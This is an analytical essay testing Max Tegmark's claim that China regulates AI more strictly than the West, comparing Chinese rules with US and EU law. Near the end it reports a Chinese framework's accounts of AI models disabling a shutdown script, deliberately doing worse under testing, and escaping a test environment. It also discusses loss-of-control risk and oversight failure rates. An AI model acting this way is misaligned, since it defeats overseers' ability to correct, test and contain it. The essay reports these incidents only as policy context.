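# Max Tegmark's claim that China regulates AI more strictly than the West

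## The "But China" objection and Tegmark's reply

Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology. Since 2023 he has pressed governments to slow development of the most capable AI systems. Opponents of a slowdown in the United States or Europe often answer that China would carry on and take the lead. Tegmark calls this the "But China" objection. He replies that China already restrains its technology companies more than America does, that China's rulers have their own reasons to prevent AI they cannot control, and that nobody would win a race to build such AI.

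### The pause letter and the objection to it

The dispute goes back to March 2023, when the institute published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak (The Guardian, 2023), but no pause followed. Tegmark later said he had never expected an immediate one. In *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, an interview for the news site Semafor (Albergotti, 2023), he said he mainly wanted people to be able to ask whether to slow down without fear of looking like Luddites.

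In April 2023, Fortune (2023) referred to "all those people, like Eric Schmidt," a former chief executive of Google, who had already said that a pause would only benefit China. Three years later, the AI researcher David Krueger said that the number one response to any talk of slowing down is "what about China?", by which he meant "we could stop, but they would keep going." He and Tegmark both spoke at a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders held on Capitol Hill in April 2026, transcribed in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Sanders said that AI companies use the same argument against bills to protect children. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticized the event, writing that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard."

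The reasoning behind these slogans is better than the slogans themselves. A lead in AI brings economic and military power, and the country that holds it can set terms for everyone else. No agreement obliges China to match a Western halt, so a Western halt would let China gain ground. That ground may be very hard to regain, because AI systems help to build their successors and an early advantage can compound. If all this is right, a Western pause would not even prevent the danger, because someone in China would still build the dangerous system, perhaps a little later, under a government that doesn't answer to Western voters.

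Tegmark's own argument makes it hard for him to dispute the point about compounding. In his first long answer to critics of the letter, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (*Time*, April 25, 2023), Tegmark (2023) mocked the idea that a six-month pause could flip the outcome of the geopolitical race. But he also argued that once AI can do AI research, the time it takes for capability to double could shrink from years to weeks or hours. On that timetable, six months is an enormous lead. His best defense, if he has one, is his further claim that whoever wins the race will lose control of the result and so will have no lead.

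### A race that nobody wins

That claim is the oldest part of the reply. In the *Time* essay, Tegmark wrote that people who raise the objection talk as if losing control to Chinese minds were scarier than losing it to "alien digital minds" with no concern for humans. They picture an arms race that either "us" or "them" will win, but he wrote that "it's probably a suicide race whose only winner is 'it.'" By "it" he meant superintelligence, which the essay defines as general intelligence far beyond the human level. In his account, it need not be evil or conscious to win, only very competent and with goals that differ from ours. He compares this to the West African black rhino, which people drove to extinction without hating rhinos.

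The argument casts doubt on the value of winning the race but leaves out whether China would hold back, which matters a great deal. Let *p* be the chance that whoever first builds superintelligence loses control of it, with disaster for every country. Suppose first that China is certain to build it. The chance of disaster is then *p* whether America holds back or races and gets there first. If there is no disaster, China wins in the first case and America wins in the second, so racing looks better for any *p* below 1. Now suppose that China will not build it. Holding back then carries no such risk, while an American program creates a risk of *p*.

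This is crude because a race leaves less time for safety work, so *p* is probably higher when two countries are racing, which favors restraint even in the first case. Still, a hawk who puts *p* at 20 percent and is sure that China will build superintelligence has no strong reason to stop. To persuade such a person, Tegmark needs to show that *p* is close to 1 or give a good reason to think that China will abstain.

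Tegmark has argued for both. In a debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, he put the chance of losing control at "definitely over 90%" if governments impose no safety standards. He cited a paper he wrote with three MIT students on recursive scalable oversight, which he described as the most popular approach to controlling superintelligence. He said control failed 92% of the time in the paper's most optimistic scenario. In the transcript Shapira published, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Ball put the chance that AI would seize the world and kill large numbers of people at about 0.01%. The two estimates cover slightly different events, since people could lose control of a system without mass death, but that difference doesn't explain such a wide gap. If Ball's figure is right, there is practically no suicide race. For readers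 whose estimates fall in between, the argument depends almost entirely on what China would do.

### When Tegmark began to cite China's restraint

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), published draft rules for generative AI services in April 2023, about two weeks before Tegmark's *Time* essay. Schmidt and others had warned that a pause would help China, and Fortune immediately cited the draft rules against this objection, writing "here's China implementing its own self-limitations." The essay's passage on China does not mention Chinese regulation and relies entirely on the argument that the AI race is a suicide race.

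On June 8, Tegmark and Krueger spoke at Tsinghua University in Beijing. *Max Tegmark & Professor David Krueger Discuss the Impact and Risks* (2023), a summary by the host institute, Tsinghua AIR, reports that Tegmark proposed using AI to help explain AI systems and to supply mathematical proofs of their safety. It records no comparison between Chinese and Western law. The next day he spoke at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a nonprofit research laboratory with government backing. Sam Altman and Geoffrey Hinton were also on the program, and Interconnected, a blog on technology and China, noted that Tegmark had come in person.

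Tegmark gave his BAAI talk in China two months after the draft rules on generative AI came out. Global Times' *Top scientists call for closer global cooperation in countering AI risks* (2023) quotes him saying that China's influence over the global AI agenda, "including AI regulation," was growing, and that its voice was therefore "really, really important." He also welcomed "Chinese wisdom and leadership." The article shows him praising China as a participant in rule-making, but it does not report him saying that Chinese rules were stricter than Western ones. The Chinese Communist Party controls Global Times, so the newspaper had every reason to print a more flattering comparison if he had offered one. A recording of the session exists, however, and he may have said more than the newspaper used. China's rules were also still a draft at the time, and the CAC did not announce the final version,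 the Interim Measures, until July 13, as Fortune (2023) reported.

In a September 2023 interview, Albergotti asked Tegmark how a pause in the West could keep China, Russia and other countries from welcoming giant computing centers. Tegmark replied that the US-China problem was "overhyped" and that lobbyists used it to derail regulation. He added that "China has cracked down more on their own tech companies than America has."

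This is narrower than the claim that China regulates AI more strictly than the West. It compares China only with America and leaves out Europe, which was then working on its own AI law. It is about "tech companies," and he named no particular rule, though the Interim Measures had been in force for a month. He also said in the same interview that the United States had no AI regulation at all, so by his account any country with a single binding rule would have been stricter than America.

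Tegmark changed his argument again in 2025. In the debate with Ball, he said he was confident that the Chinese government had "much more surveillance on DeepSeek and their companies" than the US government had on American ones. DeepSeek is one of China's leading AI developers. He may well be right, but his claim is about the Chinese government's ability to step in and doesn't imply a legal limit, because a government can watch a company closely and still let it build whatever it likes.

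### The control argument

In the 2023 interview, Tegmark said the reason for the crackdown was "obvious": the Party is intent on keeping power and is "terrified" that a company in China might create a superintelligence and topple it. This control argument is separate from the claim about strictness. China could have strict rules for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. Fortune had already suggested one such reason in April, when it described the draft as more or less the rules that the Party applies to the Chinese internet in general. The Party could also be determined to prevent superintelligence without having any law that mentions it.

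Tegmark argues that the Party puts its hold on power above everything else. Nobody knows how to control superintelligence, he reasons, so anyone who builds it is likely to lose power to it. He thinks the Party's leaders understand this, or will in time, and have the means to stop a Chinese company from building it. He concludes that they will do so, whatever America does.

Few people would dispute that China's leaders want to keep power. The argument is weaker in assuming they understand that they could not control a superintelligence, because a government that wants control and believes it can control a superintelligence has a motive to build one first. Tegmark's evidence that they understand this is mostly second-hand, a story Elon Musk told him about a meeting with Chinese officials in 2023.

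Tegmark took this argument furthest in a November 2024 interview with CNBC, republished in Newsio's *China's AI balancing act* (2024). He said that the United States did not need to persuade China of anything, and that "even if the U.S. didn't exist," the Chinese government would have an incentive not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outsmart humans. He called the race to AGI a "hopium war" because he believed it was fueled by delusional hope about controlling AGI. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told CNBC that she would not count on the Chinese Communist Party's fears to hold China back.

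In 2023 and 2025 Tegmark spoke of superintelligence, where the threat to a ruling party is easier to see. His 2024 version makes a stronger claim because it is about AGI, which requires less capability. It implies that China has little incentive to build systems that many people would consider a very useful product.

The control argument also explains why Tegmark puts national safety standards before a treaty. In the CNBC interview he imagined Washington and Beijing each imposing standards on their own companies to protect themselves, not as a favor to the other. They would then ask how to stop countries such as North Korea from building AGI, and would share an interest in pressing the rest of the world to join a moratorium. He had described much the same order to Albergotti a year earlier. The plan requires each government to see the danger for itself, but neither has to trust the other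 at the start, which answers the complaint that Beijing would sign an agreement and cheat.

### Two races

Doom Debates released *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* on November 21, 2025. A month earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. In the debate, Tegmark said that "But China" was the main reason people in Washington gave for not regulating AI, and that it was "baloney" because it treated two different races as one.

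Tegmark distinguished between two races. The first is for economic, technological and military dominance, and he said countries win it by building AI tools they can control. The second is to be first to release a superintelligence that nobody yet knows how to control. He said only the second is a suicide race, and that America could stay out of it and still compete as hard as it liked in the first.

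This concedes more to the objection than Tegmark's 2023 *Time* essay, which dismissed the geopolitical race. Here he accepted that the contest with China is real and that one side can win it, but argued that a ban on superintelligence would not make America lose it. His distinction between the two races fits the 2025 statement much better than the pause letter, which called for a pause that would have stopped the training of every model above GPT-4, including useful and controllable ones. A critic who said in 2023 that the pause would set America back in the race for tools had a fair point, and the distinction does not answer it.

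The argument then depends on distinguishing a tool from a superintelligence, and Ball challenged that distinction. He described a system that has largely solved mathematics, speeds up AI research and reasons about law better than any person. He expected something like it by about 2030 and did not think it would be dangerous in Tegmark's sense, but a statute banning superintelligence might well cover it. Tegmark answered that the law need not define superintelligence. He wanted an agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with the burden of proof on the company, much as the builder of a nuclear reactor must show that the risk of a meltdown is below a set figure. He said he would be happy to start with a single light requirement that the company make a quantitative case that its system will not overthrow the US government.

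Ball replied that such an agency would not stay so narrow. He imagined a future model that was safe and useful but displaced some jobs. A panel that was asked only whether the model would take over the world would approve it, but a board of unions and other interested parties might block it. If Ball is right, a regime meant for the suicide race would also slow the race for tools, and the "But China" objection would apply again. Tegmark agreed that this was a real danger and said he would settle for the one narrow test. His answer is reasonable, but it depends on Congress passing the narrow law and then leaving it unchanged.

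Tegmark's reply got its longest public test against Ball, who did not rely much on the China objection. When Shapira, the host, asked which outcome he feared most, Ball named tyranny. He said Chinese technological dominance would be bad but was not his nightmare.

Critics who do rely on the "But China" objection were louder in spring 2026. Sanders held his Capitol Hill panel on April 29, and two Chinese scholars, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, joined online, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reported that Bessent and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had attacked Sanders for including them. Sanders replied that if President Trump could sit down with President Xi, so could scientists from the two countries with each other. A *Washington Post* editorial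 called his position a dangerous "cooperation fantasy."

That evening, Tegmark repeated a favorite line, that America regulates AI less than it regulates sandwiches, but he did not compare American laws with China's. Xue and Zeng described China's rules. When Sanders asked about companies that oppose child-safety laws for fear of losing the AI race, Tegmark talked about a mother whose son had killed himself after long exchanges with a chatbot. He said that making such products legal because of China "makes absolutely no sense."

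Tegmark compared superintelligence to nuclear weapons in the Cold War. Reagan and Gorbachev did not trust each other, but each knew that a nuclear attack would be suicide for whoever launched it, and that the other knew this too. Tegmark expected the same logic to take hold once security officials in both countries saw that the first to build superintelligence would be the first to lose control of it. The American government does not want to be overthrown, he said, "and I suspect the Chinese one doesn't either." This is a more careful way to describe the private fears of a secretive government than his statements that the Party was "terrified" in 2023 and, in 2025, that it "would never permit" a Chinese company to build superintelligence.

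## What China's rules require, compared with Western law

Tegmark's claim is fairly easy to check because most of China's AI rules have been translated into English. China requires more of a company before it launches a public chatbot than any Western country does. But it requires very little of a company that trains a powerful model and keeps it in-house, where a superintelligence would probably first appear.

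### The rules in order

China's first binding AI rules governed recommendation algorithms, the software that picks what people see in a news or video feed. The CAC and three other agencies issued them on December 31, 2021, and they took effect in March 2022. Carnegie Endowment researcher Matt Sheehan explained in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) that the rules created a registry that later rules reuse. A company must report to the registry how it trains and deploys an algorithm and which datasets it uses. It must also conduct its own security assessment of the algorithm. These duties apply to algorithms with "public opinion properties" or the power to mobilize people, a phrase that also appears in the rules on chatbots.

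The second set covered synthetic media, or "deep synthesis," a term Tencent promoted as a blander alternative to "deepfakes." These rules require labels on synthetic content that could mislead people, registration of users under their real names, and a filing with the registry. The CAC and two ministries issued them on November 25, 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they took effect in January 2023. They formally covered most generative AI already, but CAC officials thought that rules written for deepfakes did not suit chatbots. The April draft followed on April 11, 2023. In July, the CAC and six other bodies issued the Interim Measures, which took effect on August 15.

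The Interim Measures don't include instructions for testing a chatbot. A government standards committee provided them in a document dated February 29, 2024, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard developed from this document took effect on November 1, 2025.

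Broader labeling rules had come into force two months earlier, on September 1. The full text, in the AI law database AGORA (*Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, 2025), requires providers to add labels that people can see or hear, and hidden ones in the file's metadata. Social media platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn their users. A user may ask for a file without the visible label, but the provider must then keep a log for at least six months. Caixin Global (2025) reported that the developer Zhipu AI responded by adding an "AI-generated" notice to its chatbot and a disclaimer to any text that users copy from it.

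The CAC used these labeling rules in 2026 to penalize Jianying and Jimeng AI, two apps from TikTok's owner ByteDance, according to Mills (2026) in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes that year's tougher enforcement to the labeling requirements and to new rules for particular sectors.

One of the new sets of rules, in force since July 15, 2026, covers AI companions and other chatbots that imitate people. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) also describes a duty to set up ethics committees and review AI work that may pose ethical risks. Some high-risk work that affects people's behavior, emotions or health also needs an expert review. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that these additions go beyond the main concerns of the earlier rules, which were content, algorithms and data.

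### What changed between April and July 2023

When Tegmark cites China's 2023 rules, it matters whether he means the April draft or the final text. *Translation* (Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023) gives the draft in English, and AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) reproduces an unofficial translation of the final text. The main clauses compare as follows.

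| Subject | April draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "research, development, and use" of generative AI products, and services to the public (Article 2) | Services to the public; organizations that "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public" are exempt (Article 2) |
| Accuracy of output | Output "shall be true and accurate" (Article 4) | Providers take "effective measures" to increase accuracy and reliability (Article 4) |
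| Training data | Providers must ensure its "veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" (Article 7) | Providers take "effective measures to increase the quality of training data" (Article 7) |
| Security assessment and filing | All services to the public (Article 6) | Services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" (Article 17) |
| Liability | "responsibility as the producer of the content generated by the product" (Article 5) | "responsibility as the producers of online information content" (Article 9) |
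| Illegal output | Retrain the model or take similar steps within three months (Article 15) | Act "promptly," correct the model and report to the authorities (Article 14) |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases that no other law covers (Article 20) | No separate fine; regulators can suspend the service (Article 21) |

The changes on accuracy and training data made the rules possible to obey, because no company can guarantee that a language model's output is true or that billions of web pages are accurate and objective. The final text requires companies to make a real effort, and a regulator can dispute whether they did enough.

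Liability changed much less. In both versions, the provider answers to regulators for what its chatbot produces, much as a publisher would. In private lawsuits, however, the provider is liable for harm only if it was at fault, according to an opinion on generative AI software that the Supreme People's Court issued in autumn 2026. Yablonskaya (2026) summarizes the opinion in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*.

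The removal of the fine hardly matters, since it was only about $1,500 to $15,000. Penalties in other laws still apply, and a suspension would cost a large company far more than the fine.

The exemption in Article 2, which puts research and internal use clearly outside the Interim Measures, matters most for an argument about superintelligence. The legal scholars Zou and Zhang describe the rules as aimed at the risks of "public-facing" services. How much the exemption changed the draft depends on how the draft is read. In the English translation, the draft applies to research and development in their own right, but the Chinese sentence can also mean that it applies only to those who develop or use such products to serve the public. On the second reading, the July text made an existing limit explicit.

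### Elon Musk's warning to Chinese officials

Tegmark has linked these rules to a warning from Elon Musk. In the 2025 debate with Ball, which Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* also transcribes, he said that Musk met "some quite high up people" in the Party in spring 2023 and told them that if anyone in China built superintelligence, it, rather than the Party, would run the country. By his account, there were "a lot of long faces," and China issued its "first ever AI regulations" "within a month or so." In the 2024 interview that Newsio republished, Tegmark had placed the meeting in early 2023 and the rules less than a month later.

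Musk very probably did give this warning. He was in Beijing on May 30, 2023, and described the conversation himself the following Monday. VOA's *Musk Says China Detailed Plans to Regulate AI* (2023) quotes him as telling China's leaders that a very powerful superintelligence would be "a risk to the sovereignty of the Chinese government." He added, "I think they took that concern to heart." Butts, writing in the *South China Morning Post*, also dated the warning to the May trip.

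The dates rule out the rest of the story. China had issued its first AI rules 17 months before Musk arrived. The April draft was seven weeks old by then, and DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?* gives the deadline for public comments as May 10, 20 days before the visit. Musk said he had learned in Beijing that China would start regulating AI, which VOA took to mean the draft.

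The CAC had drafted the Interim Measures before Musk came. The final version was released about six weeks after the meeting, close to "a month or so," and was softer than the draft. It also exempts research and internal use, which would be an odd response to a warning that a Chinese laboratory might build something the Party cannot control. Musk may have alarmed the people in the room, but the text contains no sign that he influenced it.

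In June 2023 China's State Council, roughly its cabinet, announced that it would begin preparing a national AI law, as Sheehan noted that summer. That announcement fits the timing better, but no evidence connects the plan to Musk. China had still not passed such a law by late 2026.

### From training to launch

Suppose that a laboratory in Beijing trains a frontier model, uses it internally for a year and then launches a chatbot.

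During training, the laboratory must follow China's general laws on data security and personal information, and it may need an ethics review if the work falls into one of the risky classes. The Interim Measures do not require the laboratory to get a license, report how much computing power it uses, or test the model for dangerous abilities.

If a developer already plans to launch a chatbot, China's national testing standard affects how it collects data. The standard, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), requires the developer to sample each source, such as a website, before collecting from it. If more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy," the developer must not use the source. Assessors later check at least 4,000 items from the filtered training data by hand, and at least 96 percent must be clean. They also run an automated check on a tenth of the data,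 at least 98 percent of which must be clean. The developer must check the model for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change its behavior.

Once the model works, the laboratory's staff use it to write code and run experiments. Article 2 exempts this use from the Interim Measures. The laboratory could set thousands of copies of the model to work on designing its successor without having to submit a security assessment to the CAC. It also would not need an assessment if it sold the model only to customers abroad. The December 2025 draft of the rules on human-like AI likewise left out in-house use and products for overseas users, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*

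Most of the duties begin when the laboratory decides to offer the chatbot to the Chinese public. A general-purpose chatbot can shape public opinion, so Article 17 applies, and the laboratory must complete a security assessment and what Chinese law calls a filing, which works much like an approval. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, writes that some companies waited several months to learn whether regulators would let them go ahead.

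The laboratory prepares for three tests under the standard:

- It writes at least 2,000 questions that might draw out unacceptable content. Assessors put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.
- It writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. Assessors try at least 300, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent.
- It writes at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, beliefs and ethnic groups. Assessors again try at least 300, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent.

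The last test prevents an obvious trick. Without it, a company could pass by training its chatbot to refuse every question about Chinese politics.

An answer is unacceptable if it contains any of 31 listed risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values," beginning with incitement to subvert state power, and nine are forms of discrimination. Twelve concern business ethics or other people's rights, including copyright and privacy. The remaining two are inaccuracy and unhelpfulness in sensitive uses such as medicine. The list does not name help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or an AI system escaping human control. An assessor might count instructions for making a weapon as a danger to national security or as terrorism, but a model could pass without anyone testing whether it can design a pathogen.

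It is unclear how strictly regulators apply the standard. Formally, it is only a recommended national standard, although its introduction says it supports the filing process. In a note on the translation, CSET questions whether the government can enforce the tougher parts in such a competitive industry. CSET (2025) had already raised the same doubt about compliance with China's generative AI standards as a group.

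After launch, the laboratory must label what the chatbot produces, handle complaints, and stop and report illegal output. It must also update its question banks at least once a month and retest the model after any important change. Article 19 requires the laboratory to explain where its training data came from or how its algorithm works if regulators ask.

### The United States and Europe in mid-2023

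Tegmark told Albergotti in September 2023 that China had cracked down more on its technology companies, and he was right about America, at least on AI law. Congress had passed no law on general-purpose AI, and the White House was relying on voluntary promises from seven companies. Nobody had to test a chatbot or register it with the federal government before releasing it.

The broader claim about the West also holds for that summer. The EU was still negotiating its AI Act. Europe had strong privacy law, which Italy's data protection authority used to force ChatGPT offline for about four weeks in the spring. That was harsher than anything the United States had done against a chatbot, but it concerned personal data and came after launch, while only China was about to require a check before launch.

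The United States briefly regulated AI training more strictly than China did. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about training runs using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### The comparison in late 2026

The US federal government still asks much less than China does before a launch. The executive order Trump signed on June 2, 2026, offers voluntary government testing of powerful new models 30 days before release. An earlier version set the period at 90 days, but Trump called off the signing because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Sheehan judges China's requirements "far more burdensome than anything in either version," and says China has had the world's heaviest AI regulation for four years.

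Tegmark is right that China makes it harder to bring a chatbot to market, but some American states now regulate risks that the Chinese test leaves out. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. These include the risk that a model helps with biological weapons or evades its developer's control. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

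If the laboratory in the example were in California and large enough, it would also have duties during the year when only its own staff used the model. SB 53 would require it to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The duty is weak because the company assesses its own risk and needs no approval from the state, but the Interim Measures have no equivalent.

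The EU has moved further since 2023. Since August 2, 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

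Europe has no equivalent of the Chinese filing, and a company can release a chatbot there without waiting for official approval. The AI Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a laboratory that never sells its model avoids most of these duties in the EU, as it would in China. Mills reports that the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, which cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, have been delayed and now start in December 2027 and August 2028.

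China's first labeling rules for AI took effect more than three years before the EU's transparency duties did in August 2026. China also regulates political content more strictly, since it requires chatbots to uphold an official set of values and neither the EU nor the United States does. The EU and California are stricter on catastrophic risk, where both impose binding duties that China's testing standard lacks.

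China may soon change this. In September 2026 it published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which extends to AI agents and open-source models, though earlier versions were guidance, not law. In November, AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) described planned standards that would cover AI systems during development and address the danger of AI escaping human control. The government had given no date for the standards.

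## Whether the rules restrain AI or protect political control

China's test for new chatbots is strict, but much of it concerns political speech. Critics of Tegmark's comparison say he mistakes censorship for safety regulation. A government can care what a chatbot says about Tiananmen Square without caring whether it can write malware or design its own successor.

### The censorship reading

The history of the rules supports these critics. The security assessment that chatbots must pass is older than ChatGPT. Angela Huyue Zhang, in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, traces it to a 2017 rule for online news and a 2018 rule for internet services that can sway public opinion. Zhang, who taught law at the University of Hong Kong when she wrote the article, adds that the CAC grew out of an office in the Communist Party's propaganda department.

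A Chinese company needs an assessment because its product may influence a lot of people. The requirement therefore covers a weak chatbot with a mass audience but not a far stronger system that finds flaws in software, as long as the company sells that system only to other businesses.

The rules cover more than censorship. In his 2023 study, Sheehan calls information control a central goal of all the main AI rules, and traces the first to the Party's anger in 2017 at ByteDance's news apps. The final version of that rule also limited price discrimination, protected delivery workers from punishing schedules and let users turn recommendations off. But these additions don't address dangerous capabilities either, so the critics' main point still holds.

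A political motive weakens Tegmark's claim about strictness, but it fits his control argument well. If the Party regulates AI to stay in power, it might stop superintelligence for the same reason. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six main risks from AI. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that one was a threat to the country's political regime. However, The Straits Times (2026), in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, reports that Chen also warned of advanced American models endangering China's critical infrastructure. A government that fears this may well want stronger models of its own.

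### How a law can encourage the firms it regulates

Zhang goes further than the censorship critics, arguing that the Interim Measures and various local AI laws "offer little protective value to the Chinese public" and mainly signal to companies and investors that the state supports them.

Legal scholars usually explain obedience to the law by fear of punishment or respect for authority. Zhang takes a third explanation from the American scholar Richard McAdams, who argues that laws also show people what others want and help them coordinate. She thinks this matters especially in China because laws there are often vague and officials answer to their superiors, so regulators and judges look to the leadership's current wishes when deciding how strictly to enforce a rule. Ministries also send conflicting messages, and investors can trust a law signed by several of them more than a speech because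 it shows which side won.

Changes between a draft and a final text are informative for the same reason. The 2017 draft of China's E-Commerce Law had eight detailed provisions on protecting data. Most of the provisions disappeared after technology companies lobbied against them, and investors concluded that the government would regulate the industry lightly. Regulators signaled the opposite in November 2020, when they published strict draft rules on online lending, halted the share offering of the payments company Ant Group a day later, and released draft antitrust guidelines the following week. Other agencies understood the message and began their own cases against technology companies.

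By the summer of 2023, that crackdown had helped cut the value of Chinese technology companies by more than $1 trillion, and youth unemployment had passed 20 percent. The CAC had written the April draft alone. The signatories of the final July version included the science and industry ministries and the state planning commission, all of which promote AI development. That version also encourages companies and universities to work together on AI. Zhang reads the involvement of these bodies, together with the softer duties, as a sign that the supporters of growth had beaten the supporters of strict control. She adds that the state invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little reason to stifle them.

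Zhang's evidence on enforcement is thinner. *Chinese Regulators Give AI Firms a Helping Hand* (Zhang, 2023) points out that the CAC cleared eight companies, including Baidu and SenseTime, within two weeks of the Interim Measures taking effect. That could mean the regulator was lenient, or that the companies had spent months preparing. The rest of her evidence is largely a forecast that agencies and courts will treat AI companies as gently as they once treated the consumer internet industry.

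The forecast has held up only in part. The Supreme People's Court's fault-based standard for generative AI software is fairly lenient toward developers. But Yablonskaya reports that, under the official commentary, developers and providers are expected to take more care as their systems become more autonomous, and that the standard is stricter for AI with a physical body. The CAC has also penalized ByteDance apps over labeling, and some companies have waited months for permission to launch.

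The local policies can also be read in more than one way. In the talk *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, counted six provincial-level governments with policies on large models, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong. The policies are mainly meant to promote development, as Zhang would expect, but they also include provisions on ethics and safety testing. China often tries out policies locally before adopting them nationally, so even a minor testing clause could matter later.

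Zhang's comparison with the West is almost the opposite of Tegmark's. She granted that only China required approval before launch, but she expected lenient enforcement to give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. She also thought President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump later revoked, offered broader protection than the Interim Measures.

She expects China's leaders to act decisively once a danger is obvious, because their legitimacy would suffer otherwise, but she fears that this may be too late. If she is right, the control argument is weaker, because it depends on the Party acting before a superintelligence exists.

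### Tools that later rules can use

In a 2023 study, Sheehan gives a different reply to the reading of the rules as censorship. He objects that some Western commentators dismiss the rules as meaningless because the Party can ignore its own laws, while others cite them only to support arguments about competition with China. He thinks both groups neglect the rules themselves. In his view, the rules change how companies build AI, and foreign regulators could learn from them even if they reject the political aims.

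To censor a model, regulators need to know where its training data came from, how to test its answers and what the company can realistically fix. They also need forms, test procedures and staff. Sheehan compares the algorithm registry to scaffolding, because it makes each new set of rules easier to build. In principle, officials could extend it to dangerous capabilities by testing models with questions about pathogens instead of Party history.

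But the skills may not carry over so easily. An official who can recognize a forbidden opinion may not know whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work. Sheehan suggested that the CAC might lose its leading role as regulation moved beyond online content. He also published his study three days before the CAC announced the softer Interim Measures, so he was analyzing the stricter draft. His argument shows that China was building the capacity to regulate AI, but that isn't enough to support Tegmark's claim, because a government can have that capacity and never use it on dangerous capabilities.

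### What official documents say about loss of control

Ng and Brian Tse, also of Concordia AI, cite more direct evidence of caution: the tests China requires before launch, and national standards and frameworks that list loss of control as a risk.

The most important of these documents is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a standards committee called TC260 publishes under the CAC's guidance. The first version, released in September 2024, says it cannot be ruled out that a future AI will acquire resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a governing principle. According to The Straits Times, an expert commentary on the CAC's website said this principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

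In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Sheehan and Singer found that the second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework kept the Party's usual focus on information content but discussed catastrophic risks in more depth than the first. The second version also contained more than 30 safety measures for the different stages of a system's life, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. One was the ability to return a model to an earlier version during research and development, a stage the Interim Measures do not cover.

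TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is much more specific. It includes reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment into outside systems. The preface describes early signs that AI is improving itself and raises the question of whether its progress could outrun human control. These concerns are very similar to those of Western researchers who worry about superintelligence.

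The same framework calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" and lists foreign export controls on chips and software among the safety risks. The aim is evidently for China to develop AI quickly and keep it under control. China may be able to do both for a while, but the framework sets no capability level at which a developer would have to stop.

It is also not directly binding. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in a television interview, republished as 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), that it is guidance, not mandatory law, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. That gives it some force, since Chinese companies have good reason to care what their regulators expect.

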